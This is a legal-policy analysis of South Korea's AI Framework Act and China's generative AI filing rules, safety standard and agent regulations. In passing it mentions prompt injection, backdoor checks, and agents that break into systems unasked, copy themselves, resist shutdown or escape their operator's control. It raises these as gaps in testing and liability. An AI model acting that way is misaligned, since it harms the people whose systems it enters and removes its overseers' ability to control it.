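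Article 32 leaves the details to a ministry notice, which is binding but ranks below the decree. Guidelines rank below the notice and are not binding. In September 2025 the ministry published a first draft of the notice, along with draft guidelines that covered monitoring, incident handling and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Baker Botts reports that the draft notice would require an operator to submit its first results within three months of confirmation that the rule applies, again within a month of any material change or new risk, and every year after that.

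The ministry then consulted on a draft in August 2026. According to BSA's comments, the draft puts the duties on developers of covered AI and on operators whose "substantial modification" of uncovered AI makes it covered. On this wording, if a software company only connects its product to a lab's covered model, the lab, not the software company, has the duties under Article 32.

The threshold is harder to apply to fine-tuned models. Suppose a lab trains an open model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and a software company fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If the model meets the other two conditions and the modification counts as substantial, the software company has the full set of duties, although it performed only about 6% of the computing. The lab has none, because its own model was below the threshold.

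BSA reasonably objects that the software company would have to assess risks from a training process that it took no part in and cannot inspect. It proposes limiting the company's duties to risks that come from the company's own changes. But in this example, nobody would then have to assess the original model, which accounts for most of the adapted model's abilities. A better rule might require the lab to hand over its test results, or give both companies duties once the combined total passes the threshold.

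The draft also seems to be more lenient toward companies that fine-tune larger base models. If the lab's model had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and met the other conditions, it would already have been covered before the software company fine-tuned it. Read literally, the draft would then leave the duties with the lab alone, even if the software company had removed the model's safeguards.

The two drafts define risk differently. Bae, Kim & Lee report that the 2025 version covered the possibility that using an AI system would infringe basic rights or endanger public safety, but only in technically foreseeable cases. The 2026 definition quoted by BSA omits that limit and covers the possibility and potential severity of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights at any point in the life cycle. A safety incident occurs when an AI failure or similar cause makes such a risk a reality, or when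 there is serious harm to public safety.

The new draft also sets much shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. BSA compares them with EU and California rules, and 김 gives New York's deadline.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|
| South Korea, 2025 draft | 7 days after a serious incident |
| South Korea, 2026 draft | 24 hours after learning of it; first measures within 7 days of that report, and final results within 15 days of it |
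| EU, high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 days if it may have caused a death; 2 days for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |

BSA wants more time for the first report and no fixed deadline for the last, which must explain the cause, the extent of the damage, how the company removed any remaining risk, and how it will prevent a repeat. The last report's 15-day deadline may well be too short to find the cause of a complicated failure. BSA's objection to the 24-hour deadline for the first report is less convincing, because the company only has to tell the ministry that an incident has occurred, and California has the same deadline for its most urgent cases.

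BSA's stronger objection is that the definition of an incident is too broad. Because basic rights include so much, a chatbot's false statement about a named person could qualify. BSA expects companies to report too much, leaving officials to search for the serious cases among trivial ones. It also warns that some companies might assess fewer risks to avoid having to report them. BSA would limit reports to concrete harm such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That limit would be easier to apply, but it would exclude a large privacy breach that caused no injuries and little property loss.

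It is also unclear when the 24 hours begin. A company may suspect an incident on Monday, have good reason by Wednesday to believe it happened, and confirm it the following week. BSA wants the 24 hours to start at confirmation, but a company could then delay its first report by investigating slowly.

BSA mainly asks the ministry to put the notice on hold. In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group, in which BSA takes part, to look for improvements to the Act. The group is expected to consider whether compute is still the right measure, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and which companies should bear them. BSA argues that a binding notice would prejudge those questions and force companies to build procedures they might soon have to change. But waiting would leave operators with a legal duty and only non-binding guidance on how to meet it.

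The notice was still a draft when BSA commented in August. 김's overview of November 14 sets out the three conditions and the general duties but mentions neither a notice nor a 24-hour deadline, so the ministry may not have issued a final version by then. A company should check for one before relying on the draft's deadlines. The duties in Article 32 itself apply in the meantime.

### Foreign developers

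The Act applies to AI systems outside South Korea if they affect users or markets in the country, according to Cooley. It therefore covers a California lab that sells access to its model in Seoul, even if the lab trains the model on servers in Texas.

A foreign operator without an office in South Korea also has to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of the three size tests described earlier (total revenue, revenue from AI services or Korean users). For the user test, the operator averages its daily users over the last three months of the previous year. The requirement can also apply to a smaller company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order. According to Shin & Kim, the representative submits the results of the Article 32 safety measures, requests confirmation of high-impact AI, and helps carry out the duties for such AI.

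A company can also have duties under Article 32 without having to appoint a representative. This would be true of a new lab with rich investors, no revenue and a few thousand Korean users if it released a model that met the three safety conditions.

South Korea's law has an exclusion for defense and national security, which according to Cooley covers AI systems for national security purposes or those that a presidential decree designates. The clearest case is a model built only for the army. A lab that sells the same model to the army and the public would be unwise to rely on the exclusion for its public service.

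### Fines and the grace period

The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company with 1 trillion won in annual revenue, enough to require a domestic representative, would lose 0.003% of that revenue.

If a lab skips its Article 32 risk assessment, the ministry would have to investigate and order the lab to comply, and could fine it only if it refused. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, lists three grounds for the fine: failing to notify users about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order from the minister to stop or correct something. Cooley adds refusing an inspection. The order is a more serious threat than the fine because, according to Cooley, the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that endangers safety, and even a short suspension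 would probably cost a large AI company far more.

The ministry is not yet taking any step of that process, because the grace period covers investigations, corrective orders and fines, according to Shin & Kim. Ordinary enforcement can begin on January 22, 2027 at the earliest.

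## Deciding whether a use is high-impact in South Korea

South Korea's AI Framework Act also puts duties on companies that offer "high-impact AI" for sensitive work. This category does not depend on training compute, so even a small model can qualify.

An AI system counts as high-impact if people use it in one of the fields listed in Article 2 and it is capable of seriously affecting human life, physical safety or basic rights. Article 33 requires operators to check this before they offer the system.

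### The listed fields

In CSET's translation, Article 2 lists ten fields, and a presidential decree can add more. In a January 2026 guideline, the science ministry narrowed most of the listed fields to particular cases. The table is based on the summary in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), by a Seoul law professor who sits on the president's AI strategy council.

| Field in the Act | Cases in the ministry's guideline |
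|---|---|
| Energy supply | Fully automated electricity supply |
| Drinking water production | Fully automated water supply |
| Health care services | Services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene |
| Medical devices | Devices in the highest risk class |
| Nuclear materials and facilities | Certain facilities |
| Biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests | Certain uses |
| Judgments with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loans | Fully automated hiring; certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects |
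| Transport | Self-driving cars at Level 4 or above; self-navigating ships and aircraft; trains; certain facilities and systems |
| Public bodies' decisions that affect the public | Fully automated decisions on eligibility, ranking and costs for certain services |
| Assessment of schoolchildren | Level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools |

The field depends on what the AI is used for, not on the company's industry. For example, if a car-parts maker uses AI to screen job applicants, that AI falls in the hiring field, according to *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column on the news site iNews24 by Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at the Korean firm Yoon & Yang.

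According to Park, the ministry believes that few systems currently qualify as high-impact under the guideline apart from Level 4 cars, which drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over. Even these cars may have few duties under the Act, because the enforcement decree exempts self-driving cars, self-navigating ships, digital medical products and nuclear facilities from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sector's laws.

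### How serious the risk must be

According to Lee, the ministry judges seriousness by considering how far the harm could spread, how severe and frequent it could be, what would happen if the system malfunctioned, and how much people actually intervene. The test has no numerical threshold.

He compares two tools. One corrects typing errors in résumés, and the other scores and ranks applicants. Both are used in hiring, but only the second in effect decides who is rejected.

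Companies often argue that a person makes the final decision. Lee doubts that this helps if the person just copies the AI's ranking. A screen with only an "approve" button may even count against the company, because it leaves a record that the human review was a formality.

A company could count how often its staff overrule the software. If recruiters changed only 3 of 1,000 recommendations, the company would struggle to show that they were exercising their own judgment, though a low figure could also mean that the software is good. Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who raised the problem of banks' in-house AI in November, wants a clearer standard for such cases. ZDNet Korea reported that companies currently have to work out for themselves how much an AI score influenced each result.

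### Asking the ministry to confirm

The ministry expects companies to judge for themselves first whether a system is high-impact, and to ask only if they are still unsure. The help desk gives free advice but doesn't rule on the question. To get a ruling, a company files an online request, which must include an overview of the training data. The minister can consult an expert committee before answering.

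Lee warns that the ministry can take a long time to answer and can extend the response period, so companies should allow for this in their release schedules. He also advises companies that conclude a system is not high-impact to keep a written record of which field they compared it with and why they judged the risk not to be serious. Without this record, a company can't prove that it did the review.

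Skipping the review seems to carry no penalty of its own. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the breaches that the ministry can investigate, and the review requirement in Article 33 is not among them. But a company that skips the review and turns out to have high-impact AI will probably have none of the required safeguards, which the ministry can investigate.

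### The duties

Under Article 34, an operator that provides high-impact AI must:

- set up and run a risk management plan;
- plan how to explain the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as is technically feasible;
- set up and run a plan to protect users;
- have people manage and supervise the AI;
- keep documents that prove it took these measures.

The ministry's guideline divides some of this work by role. Developers prepare the grounds for explaining results and the overview of the training data, while utilization operators write and carry out the explanation policy. Both manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records.

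Operators must also tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact AI. According to DLA Piper, the ministry can fine a company directly for failing to do so, but it must issue an order before it can fine a company for breaching Article 32 or 34.

Article 35 adds a weaker duty to "endeavor" to assess a product's effect on people's basic rights before offering it. Public bodies must give priority to products that have had this assessment. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* calls this use of government purchasing relatively novel. The priority gives a company that sells to hospitals or city governments a commercial incentive to do the assessment, but gives little incentive to one that sells only to private employers.

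### Example: hiring software

Suppose a manufacturer chooses whom to interview using a program that scores job applicants. This use is in the hiring field, and it is high-impact if the manufacturer automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. It probably isn't high-impact if a recruiter reads every application and treats the score as one piece of evidence, because the guideline covers only fully automated hiring.

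The difficult case is a recruiter who approves the program's list without reading the applications. By Lee's reasoning, this use is high-impact too. But the vendor has to classify the program before selling it and may not know how carefully customers will check the results. Stating the intended use in the contract would be sensible, and Lee advises customers to secure a contractual right to the developer's classification and the evidence behind it.

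Park uses a similar chain of companies to show whom the law protects. On the ministry's reading, the vendor and the startup are operators, the manufacturer is a "user", and the applicant is neither. The vendor's duty to protect users is therefore mainly a duty to the manufacturer, which could have protected itself by contract. Park considers this worse than environmental law, which protects everyone a dangerous product might harm, not just its buyers.

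Applicants can rely on Article 3, which DLA Piper says lets people affected by AI ask for a clear explanation of how it reached a result. But the Korea Legislation Research Institute translates that article's title as "Basic principles and the State's responsibilities", and breaching it is not grounds for a fine. The impact assessment also covers people other than users, but companies only have to try to do one.

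The ministry's reading would also exclude a bank that screens its own borrowers with AI, whether the bank built the software or bought it. Relying on this reading is risky because the guideline doesn't bind the courts, and Park thinks the Act's wording more naturally covers businesses that put AI to use, such as the manufacturer. In September the ministry was revising its guidance to make the criteria and duties more specific, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. A month later a business federation was still objecting, in a list of 19 proposed changes to the Act, that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI for customers, according to Busan Ilbo.

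### Example: an energy-grid controller

Suppose a company sells software that balances a regional power grid by switching generators and lines on and off without human approval. This is fully automated electricity supply, and a malfunction could cut power to homes and hospitals, so the software passes both tests regardless of the size of its model.

A version that only forecasts demand and recommends actions to an engineer probably falls outside the guideline. But if the engineer has only a few seconds to respond and always accepts the recommendation, the two versions are about equally dangerous.

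The Act gives the grid controller the same duties as the hiring program, although they need different safeguards. Park argues that a rejected applicant needs to know the criteria for the decision, while for safety systems it is more useful to disclose safety standards, test procedures and incident logs. Human oversight also differs, because a recruiter can decide each case, but a person supervising a grid controller can only watch it and step in during an emergency.

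Under the guideline, developers should provide a way to shut the system down and should inspect it regularly. This is possible for a developer with a permanent link to the control room, but not for one that sold the software and has no further access. Park objects that developers usually lack the means to intervene once a customer is running the system.

### Insurance prices, automated trading and promotions

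Kang also asked in November whether the high-impact category covers AI that sets insurance premiums, trades shares automatically or helps with personnel decisions other than hiring. She complained that companies can't predict the answer, but did not argue that all of these uses should be high-impact.

The Act's wording covers judgments and evaluations with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, and hiring and loans are only examples. Lee thinks staff appraisals, promotions and decisions on whether to insure someone could all qualify. It is less clear whether setting an insurance price does. A small discount for careful drivers hardly affects anyone's rights, but a premium that a sick person can't afford has much the same effect as a refusal.

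Automated trading fits the wording least. A faulty program can lose someone's savings, but it evaluates shares rather than people. A program that assesses a customer's income and risk tolerance before deciding which investments to offer would come closer to fitting it.

According to Kang, some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but are not legally high-impact. This seems a reasonable precaution, since such services could become high-impact under a later guideline or amendment.

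### Coding and security agents

The ten fields include neither software development nor cybersecurity. An agent that writes and runs code, or searches a company's network for weaknesses, is therefore not high-impact unless someone deploys it in a listed field. For example, the same agent would fall within the energy field if an electricity company let it run the grid.

The definition also depends on the field in which people use the AI. This suits a tool that operates only in the field its owner chose, but an agent with internet access might get into a hospital's computers while working for a software company, even though nobody was using it for health care.

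Article 32 would cover the agent if its model met all three conditions for high-performance AI. Neither set of rules would cover an agent built on an open model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. Park points out that the guidelines don't settle whether the high-impact rules cover general-purpose models, so it is also unclear what duties the developer of such a model has when a customer uses it in a listed field.

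The Act does little to settle who should pay if an agent causes damage. Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, speaking at the same seminar as Kang, said that an agent can make many decisions in a short time, so it is hard to find the one that went wrong. He wants the law to separate the roles of the developer and the companies that assemble and run the service, and to require records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. He also asked who should be responsible when a model works properly at delivery but becomes defective after further training or an update.

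Jung thinks human approval is not a simple solution, because a check after the agent has finished may come too late, and approving every step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. He would identify the actions that need approval beforehand and leave the rest to the agent. To help victims, he wants lawmakers to consider how the Act should connect with existing liability rules and insurance.

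### The 2026 amendment bills

Two bills would bring more agents and models under the Act, according to 안. On June 25, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers proposed requiring operators to set limits on an agent's authority in advance and manage the security and malfunction risks of connecting it to outside systems. The proposal would cover a coding agent regardless of its field of use or training compute. But if the duty applies only to operators that "provide" AI, it might not cover a lab testing an agent internally.

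On August 3, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other lawmakers proposed a bill to have the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The bill could cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold, but only after officials recognized the danger.

A third bill, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and other lawmakers, would classify AI as high-impact if it significantly influences job placement, the allocation of tasks or personnel management. This would settle some of Kang's questions about the workplace.

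These were among nine bills that lawmakers introduced between June 22 and August 3 to amend the Act. On August 7, two were open for public comment and the other seven were with the Assembly's science committee. An amendment that passed in October dealt with training data and data sharing, according to the news agency Newspim. The bills on agents and high-risk models were apparently still pending in early December, so they don't yet change which systems are subject to duties.

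### The council's decision and the case for waiting

On November 6 the national AI strategy council decided that ministries should amend the AI Framework Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. Lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*).

The council also wants to clarify companies' existing duties instead of adding new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The bills by Kim Hyun and Kim Sung-won follow the first principle by amending the existing Act, but both would add duties or controls. Kim Sung-won's bill could also meet an objection because the council prefers a separate law for defense and national security. The council's principles guide ministries, but the Assembly can still pass either bill.

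There are good reasons to wait before adding new rules. The Act has been in force for less than a year, and the ministry is still revising its guidance and has not begun ordinary enforcement. Jung wants the government to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before legislating. This could show, for example, whether limits on agents' authority would prevent accidents or mostly create paperwork for small companies.

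Others think the law already requires too little. According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, the decree's September 2025 draft made the Act's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, argued on November 25 that checking products before release is not enough for AI that acts on its own. She proposed graded licenses for AI developers and identifiers for agents, similar to car license plates, according to Electronic Times.

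The case for waiting is stronger for insurance pricing than for agents. An insurer knows who its customers are and can correct or refund a premium. An agent can damage the systems of a company that never agreed to use it, and may leave no record of how it got in. The council allows for fast legislation, but only once misuse of AI has created a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights that existing laws can't handle, and an agent that breaks into a system without being told to may not count as misuse.

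## Deciding whether a service must be filed in China

China's main rule for generative AI depends on who can use the service, whereas South Korea's rules depend on a model's training compute or the field in which people use it. A company in China may therefore have to file a chatbot built on a tiny model, but it does not have to file even the country's largest model if it built that model and uses it only internally.

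The rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other departments in July 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* and Digital Policy Alert's *China* each provide an unofficial English translation.

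A company can work through the rule with three questions:

1. Does the service generate content for the public in mainland China?
2. Does it have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities"?
3. Does it run on the company's own model, or does it call a model that another company has already filed?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the company doesn't have to file. The answer to the third determines whether it must file or go through a lighter procedure called registration.

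### Is the service for the public in mainland China?

Article 2 applies the Measures to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Software that only scores loan applicants generates no such content, so the Measures don't cover it.

The same article excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The exclusion applies regardless of the model's size or ability. For example, a bank can give an AI assistant to 50,000 employees without filing it.

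The Measures don't define "public", which leaves some hard cases. One is a lab that only sells other companies access to its model through a programming interface (API). Article 22 counts this as providing a service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). If any business can sign up, the lab is probably serving the public. A private connection for one sister company probably isn't a public service. A newspaper whose reporters draft articles with an in-house model is harder to classify, because the public reads the output but can't use the model. The exclusion probably applies, since the newspaper offers readers articles, not a generative AI service.

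Whether the users are in mainland China also matters. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the national safety standard for these services, explains that the Chinese word for "domestic" means inside the borders of mainland China, so Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan count as outside. A Shenzhen company whose chatbot serves only customers in Hong Kong or Brazil therefore doesn't need to file it under the Measures, even if it trained the model in Shenzhen. The company would be wise to block mainland users, since a sentence excluding them in the terms of service would be weak evidence if thousands of them had accounts.

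A foreign company that serves the mainland public is covered wherever its servers are. If its service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking access.

The filing duty is less certain for open-weight models. The Measures regulate services rather than models, so on a literal reading, whoever runs the model for the public must file. The question seldom matters for the large Chinese labs, because most of them also offer a public chatbot and must file anyway.

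### Public opinion and social mobilization

The final Measures require a security assessment only for generative AI services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities, according to the Library of Congress. Article 17 also requires providers of these services to file their algorithms under separate rules from 2022. The first draft, from April 2023, would have required a security assessment before any generative AI service opened to the public.

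The phrase predates today's chatbots. A 2018 regulation on security assessments, from the CAC and the police ministry, applies it to forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, live streams and similar services, and to any other service that gives the public a channel to express opinions or can mobilize people to take part in particular activities. Regulators worried that a rumor or a call to protest could spread quickly among many users.

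A chatbot does not clearly fit this definition. It answers one person at a time, and others see an answer only if that person shares it. But a popular chatbot can give millions of people the same answer to a political question.

The regulator seems to read the phrase broadly enough to cover phone assistants, which are very different from forums. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所), reports that in July 2026 the regulator announced that seven AI services running on phones had completed filing, including Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI and Huawei's Xiaoyi. These filings don't prove that the law required them, because a cautious company may file anyway. Still, any company that offers an open-ended text or image generator to the general public should assume that the phrase covers its service.

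The case against filing is stronger for a narrow tool. A furniture shop's program that turns a floor plan into a picture of a furnished room gives users no way to share opinions, at least if they can't enter free text. The shop could ask the local office of the CAC before launch and keep the answer. Even if it doesn't have to file, the other duties in the Measures apply, including those on lawful training data, illegal content and personal information.

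The same phrase appears in China's two earlier sets of AI rules, on recommendation algorithms (2022) and "deep synthesis" (2023), which covers synthetic text, voices, images and virtual people. The deep synthesis rules require both the company that offers such a service and the company that supplies the technology to file their algorithms, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). A lab that provides a voice-cloning model to a video app may therefore have to file an algorithm even though it never deals with the public.

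### Filing and registration

The CAC publishes a list of approved services about every two months. Its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), explains two procedures, filing and registration. Providers apply for both through the CAC's local office. The national CAC completes filings, while the local office handles registrations itself. Registration is only for applications or functions that directly call the capabilities of a filed model, through an API or by other means.

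A company that trains its own model and offers it to the public must therefore file. A company that fine-tunes another firm's model should also file, because fine-tuning changes the parameters and the original test results may no longer hold. The answer is less clear for a company that runs an unmodified open model on its own servers, since the words "other means" could be read to allow registration. Filing is safer, because the company controls its copy's filters and updates, and the original developer can no longer correct that copy.

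The supermarket assistant from the earlier sections needs only registration if it sends shoppers' questions to a filed Chinese model. It needs filing if the software company fine-tunes an open model on recipes and hosts it. If the assistant calls an American model that nobody has filed in China, it can't use registration.

Once an application is online, its provider must show users which filed or registered service it uses, including the model's name and its filing or registration number. Outsiders can look for this information as a first check on whether a Chinese app has gone through either procedure.

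The totals in the table come from the October notice and from reports of earlier notices: MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

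| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed filing, compared with 446 in all of 2025. New registrations increased more over the same periods, from 330 to 520, and 224 of the 520 came in September and October. These figures don't show how many different models are in use, because they count services and applications, and hundreds of registered apps may call the same few models.

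Stricter enforcement may explain part of the increase. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against several kinds of AI abuse, including failure to file or register, weak content filters and missing labels on AI-generated content. By July it had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to a digest by 植德律师事务所. The digest doesn't give a separate figure for unfiled services. It reports that Huawei added a filing check to its app store's review, which could block unfiled apps before any official has looked at them.

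### What the safety assessment tests

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 describes how to assess a generative AI service. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and, according to its introduction, supports filing and registration. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it isn't binding in the way the Measures are, but a provider that ignores it would need some other way to satisfy the regulator. CSET, which translated the standard, finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the competition among Chinese AI companies and their rapid model releases.

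The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy |
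| Failures in specialized services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine, finance or automatic control |

The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The provider also needs two smaller banks to test whether the model refuses the right questions.

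| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the 31 risks in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A provider cannot pass the third test with a model that refuses every sensitive question, or with a filter that blocks every question mentioning the government. The test's questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health.

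A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. A service can then add keyword filters and a second model that checks each answer, so users should see fewer bad answers than the test finds.

The pass mark applies to the average across all risks, so a model can pass while failing completely on one of them. If a provider's question bank has 2,000 questions, 20 of them about trade secrets, a model that answers all 20 badly loses only 1 percentage point, provided the test sample has the same proportion of trade-secret questions as the bank.

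Providers can also train their models for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. A high score may therefore partly reflect practice on similar questions, although providers must update the question banks at least once a month.

The assessment starts with the training data. The provider has to sample each source and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". For each type of data, such as text or images, people then check at least 4,000 filtered items, 96% of which must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, 98% of which must pass.

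The standard's computer security rules are mostly meant to protect the AI service from attackers. Providers must audit the code they use, check the model for backdoors, and keep the computers used for training separate from those that serve users. They must also watch for injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make the model misbehave.

None of the tests measures whether the model could attack someone else's computer. A request for ransomware could fall under the standard's catch-all for content that Chinese law prohibits, so an evaluator might mark a helpful answer as a failure. That would test whether the model is willing to help, but not how dangerous its help would be. To measure ability, an evaluator would have to give the model tools and a simulated network and see how far its attack got.

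The standard gives even less attention to loss of control. It has no test for whether an agent goes beyond its instructions, copies itself or resists being shut down. Services for critical infrastructure or automatic control need protection that fits the risk, so an evaluator could reasonably ask about limits on an agent in those services. But the standard sets no score for such limits, and the evaluator's task is to check the provider's technical plans.

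Some companies do more than the standard tests. The law firm 植德律师事务所 reports that MiniMax identifies and blocks attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. But two models with the same score on the 31 risks can differ greatly in their ability to break into a network, and the filing list doesn't show that difference.

### Rules that apply before or without a public launch

In 2023, China's science ministry and nine other bodies issued trial measures on the ethics review of science and technology, effective that December. Unlike the filing rules, these measures apply to research, so a project can need review years before it has any users.

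The measures include a list of high-risk research that needs two reviews. The institution's own ethics committee does the first, and a panel of outside experts then checks the result. Three entries matter most for AI:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilize public opinion or guide social consciousness;
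- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or personal health.

The third entry is the closest China's binding rules come to a trigger based on what an AI system can do on its own. It clearly covers research on software that would run a chemical plant without an operator. It may or may not cover a coding agent. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, as CSET's translators note about the generative AI standard, so the entry could cover a lab developing an agent that probes computer networks even if nobody's health is at risk. But the entry also depends on the situation for which the lab is building the system, and a general-purpose agent isn't built for a single situation.

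The measures bind institutions but leave much of the judgment to each institution's own committee. In August 2025 the industry ministry consulted on separate ethics rules for AI, so a lab should check which text now applies before relying on the 2023 list.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026, with a new article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law is binding, but the article gives companies no specific duty and sets no threshold. It matters in practice because it gives regulators a firmer basis for writing detailed rules later.

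The rest of the law applies to AI companies as it does to any company that runs a network. They must protect their systems and respond to security incidents, whether or not the public can use their models.

China's cybersecurity standards committee and its national computer emergency team published the **AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0** in September 2025. It discusses the dangers missing from the filing tests, including loss of human control, AI-assisted cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. It also proposes grading AI risks. But the framework is guidance, so companies are not required to follow it. Its most likely effect is on future standards, since the standards committee drafts them.

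### New rules for agents

In 2026 Chinese authorities began to address agents specifically. Three ministries issued a document on the proper use and development of agents, which names 19 typical uses, according to *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The document is a policy opinion, which normally directs officials and encourages companies without creating a filing duty or a penalty. The Xinhua report also cites survey data that 40.3% of Chinese companies had adopted agents by the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the end of 2024, and lists privacy leaks, actions beyond an agent's authority and loss of control over its behavior as obstacles to wider use.

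Seven national standards followed in June. They specify how agents identify themselves, find each other, work together and use outside tools, according to Li (2026), in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*. Identifying an agent could help an investigator trace an accident, but only if the agent uses the standard, and an agent that had escaped its operator's control might not.

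The industry ministry went further on November 6 with a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and other telecom devices with a preinstalled agent. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026) reports that the notice calls for risk assessment and better testing before such devices can connect to China's telecom networks. The notice covers the agent's use of permissions, its communications, data security and how it carries out tasks. Before sending a major change to phones already in use, the company must prepare an upgrade plan, have experts evaluate it and seek opinions. The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps.

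Under the November notice, whether a service must be filed depends on the device. 周 and colleagues describe a Nubia phone whose owner says he is going home at six and needs a car. The agent works out the time and destination, opens a ride-hailing app and chooses the car and route. The phone's AI model was one of the seven that completed filing in July, so it should already have been tested with questions about subversion and discrimination. The November notice addresses what the agent may do with the owner's apps and money, which those questions don't cover. The notice doesn't apply to a company that runs the same agent in a data center with no phone involved.

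Companion chatbots have had their own rules since July 15. The Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction prohibit services designed to replace real social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. According to the law firm 植德律师事务所, a provider also can't reduce its legal responsibility by blaming the machine's autonomous behavior. The Measures cover only services that imitate human interaction, though that principle would be useful for agents in general.

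Twenty organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, also launched a pact on agents on November 4, led by a research institute under the industry ministry. Its eight commitments include better defenses against attacks and stronger internal oversight, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The pact is self-regulation, so breaking it isn't a breach of law.

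China's general rules for websites and apps may soon cover AI too. In July 2026 the CAC consulted for a second time on a revision of the 2000 regulation on internet information services. CCTV News's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft has a part on "intelligent information services" and repeats the duty to assess services with public opinion attributes. The draft, reproduced in 卢's *《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), would also require providers to prevent, detect and stop the use of their services for crime, keep records and tell the police.

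That last duty covers services that somebody uses to commit a crime, so it may not apply to every incident involving an agent. If an agent broke into a computer without anyone asking it to, the provider could argue that nobody had used the service to commit a crime.

### Plans for frontier models and a general AI law

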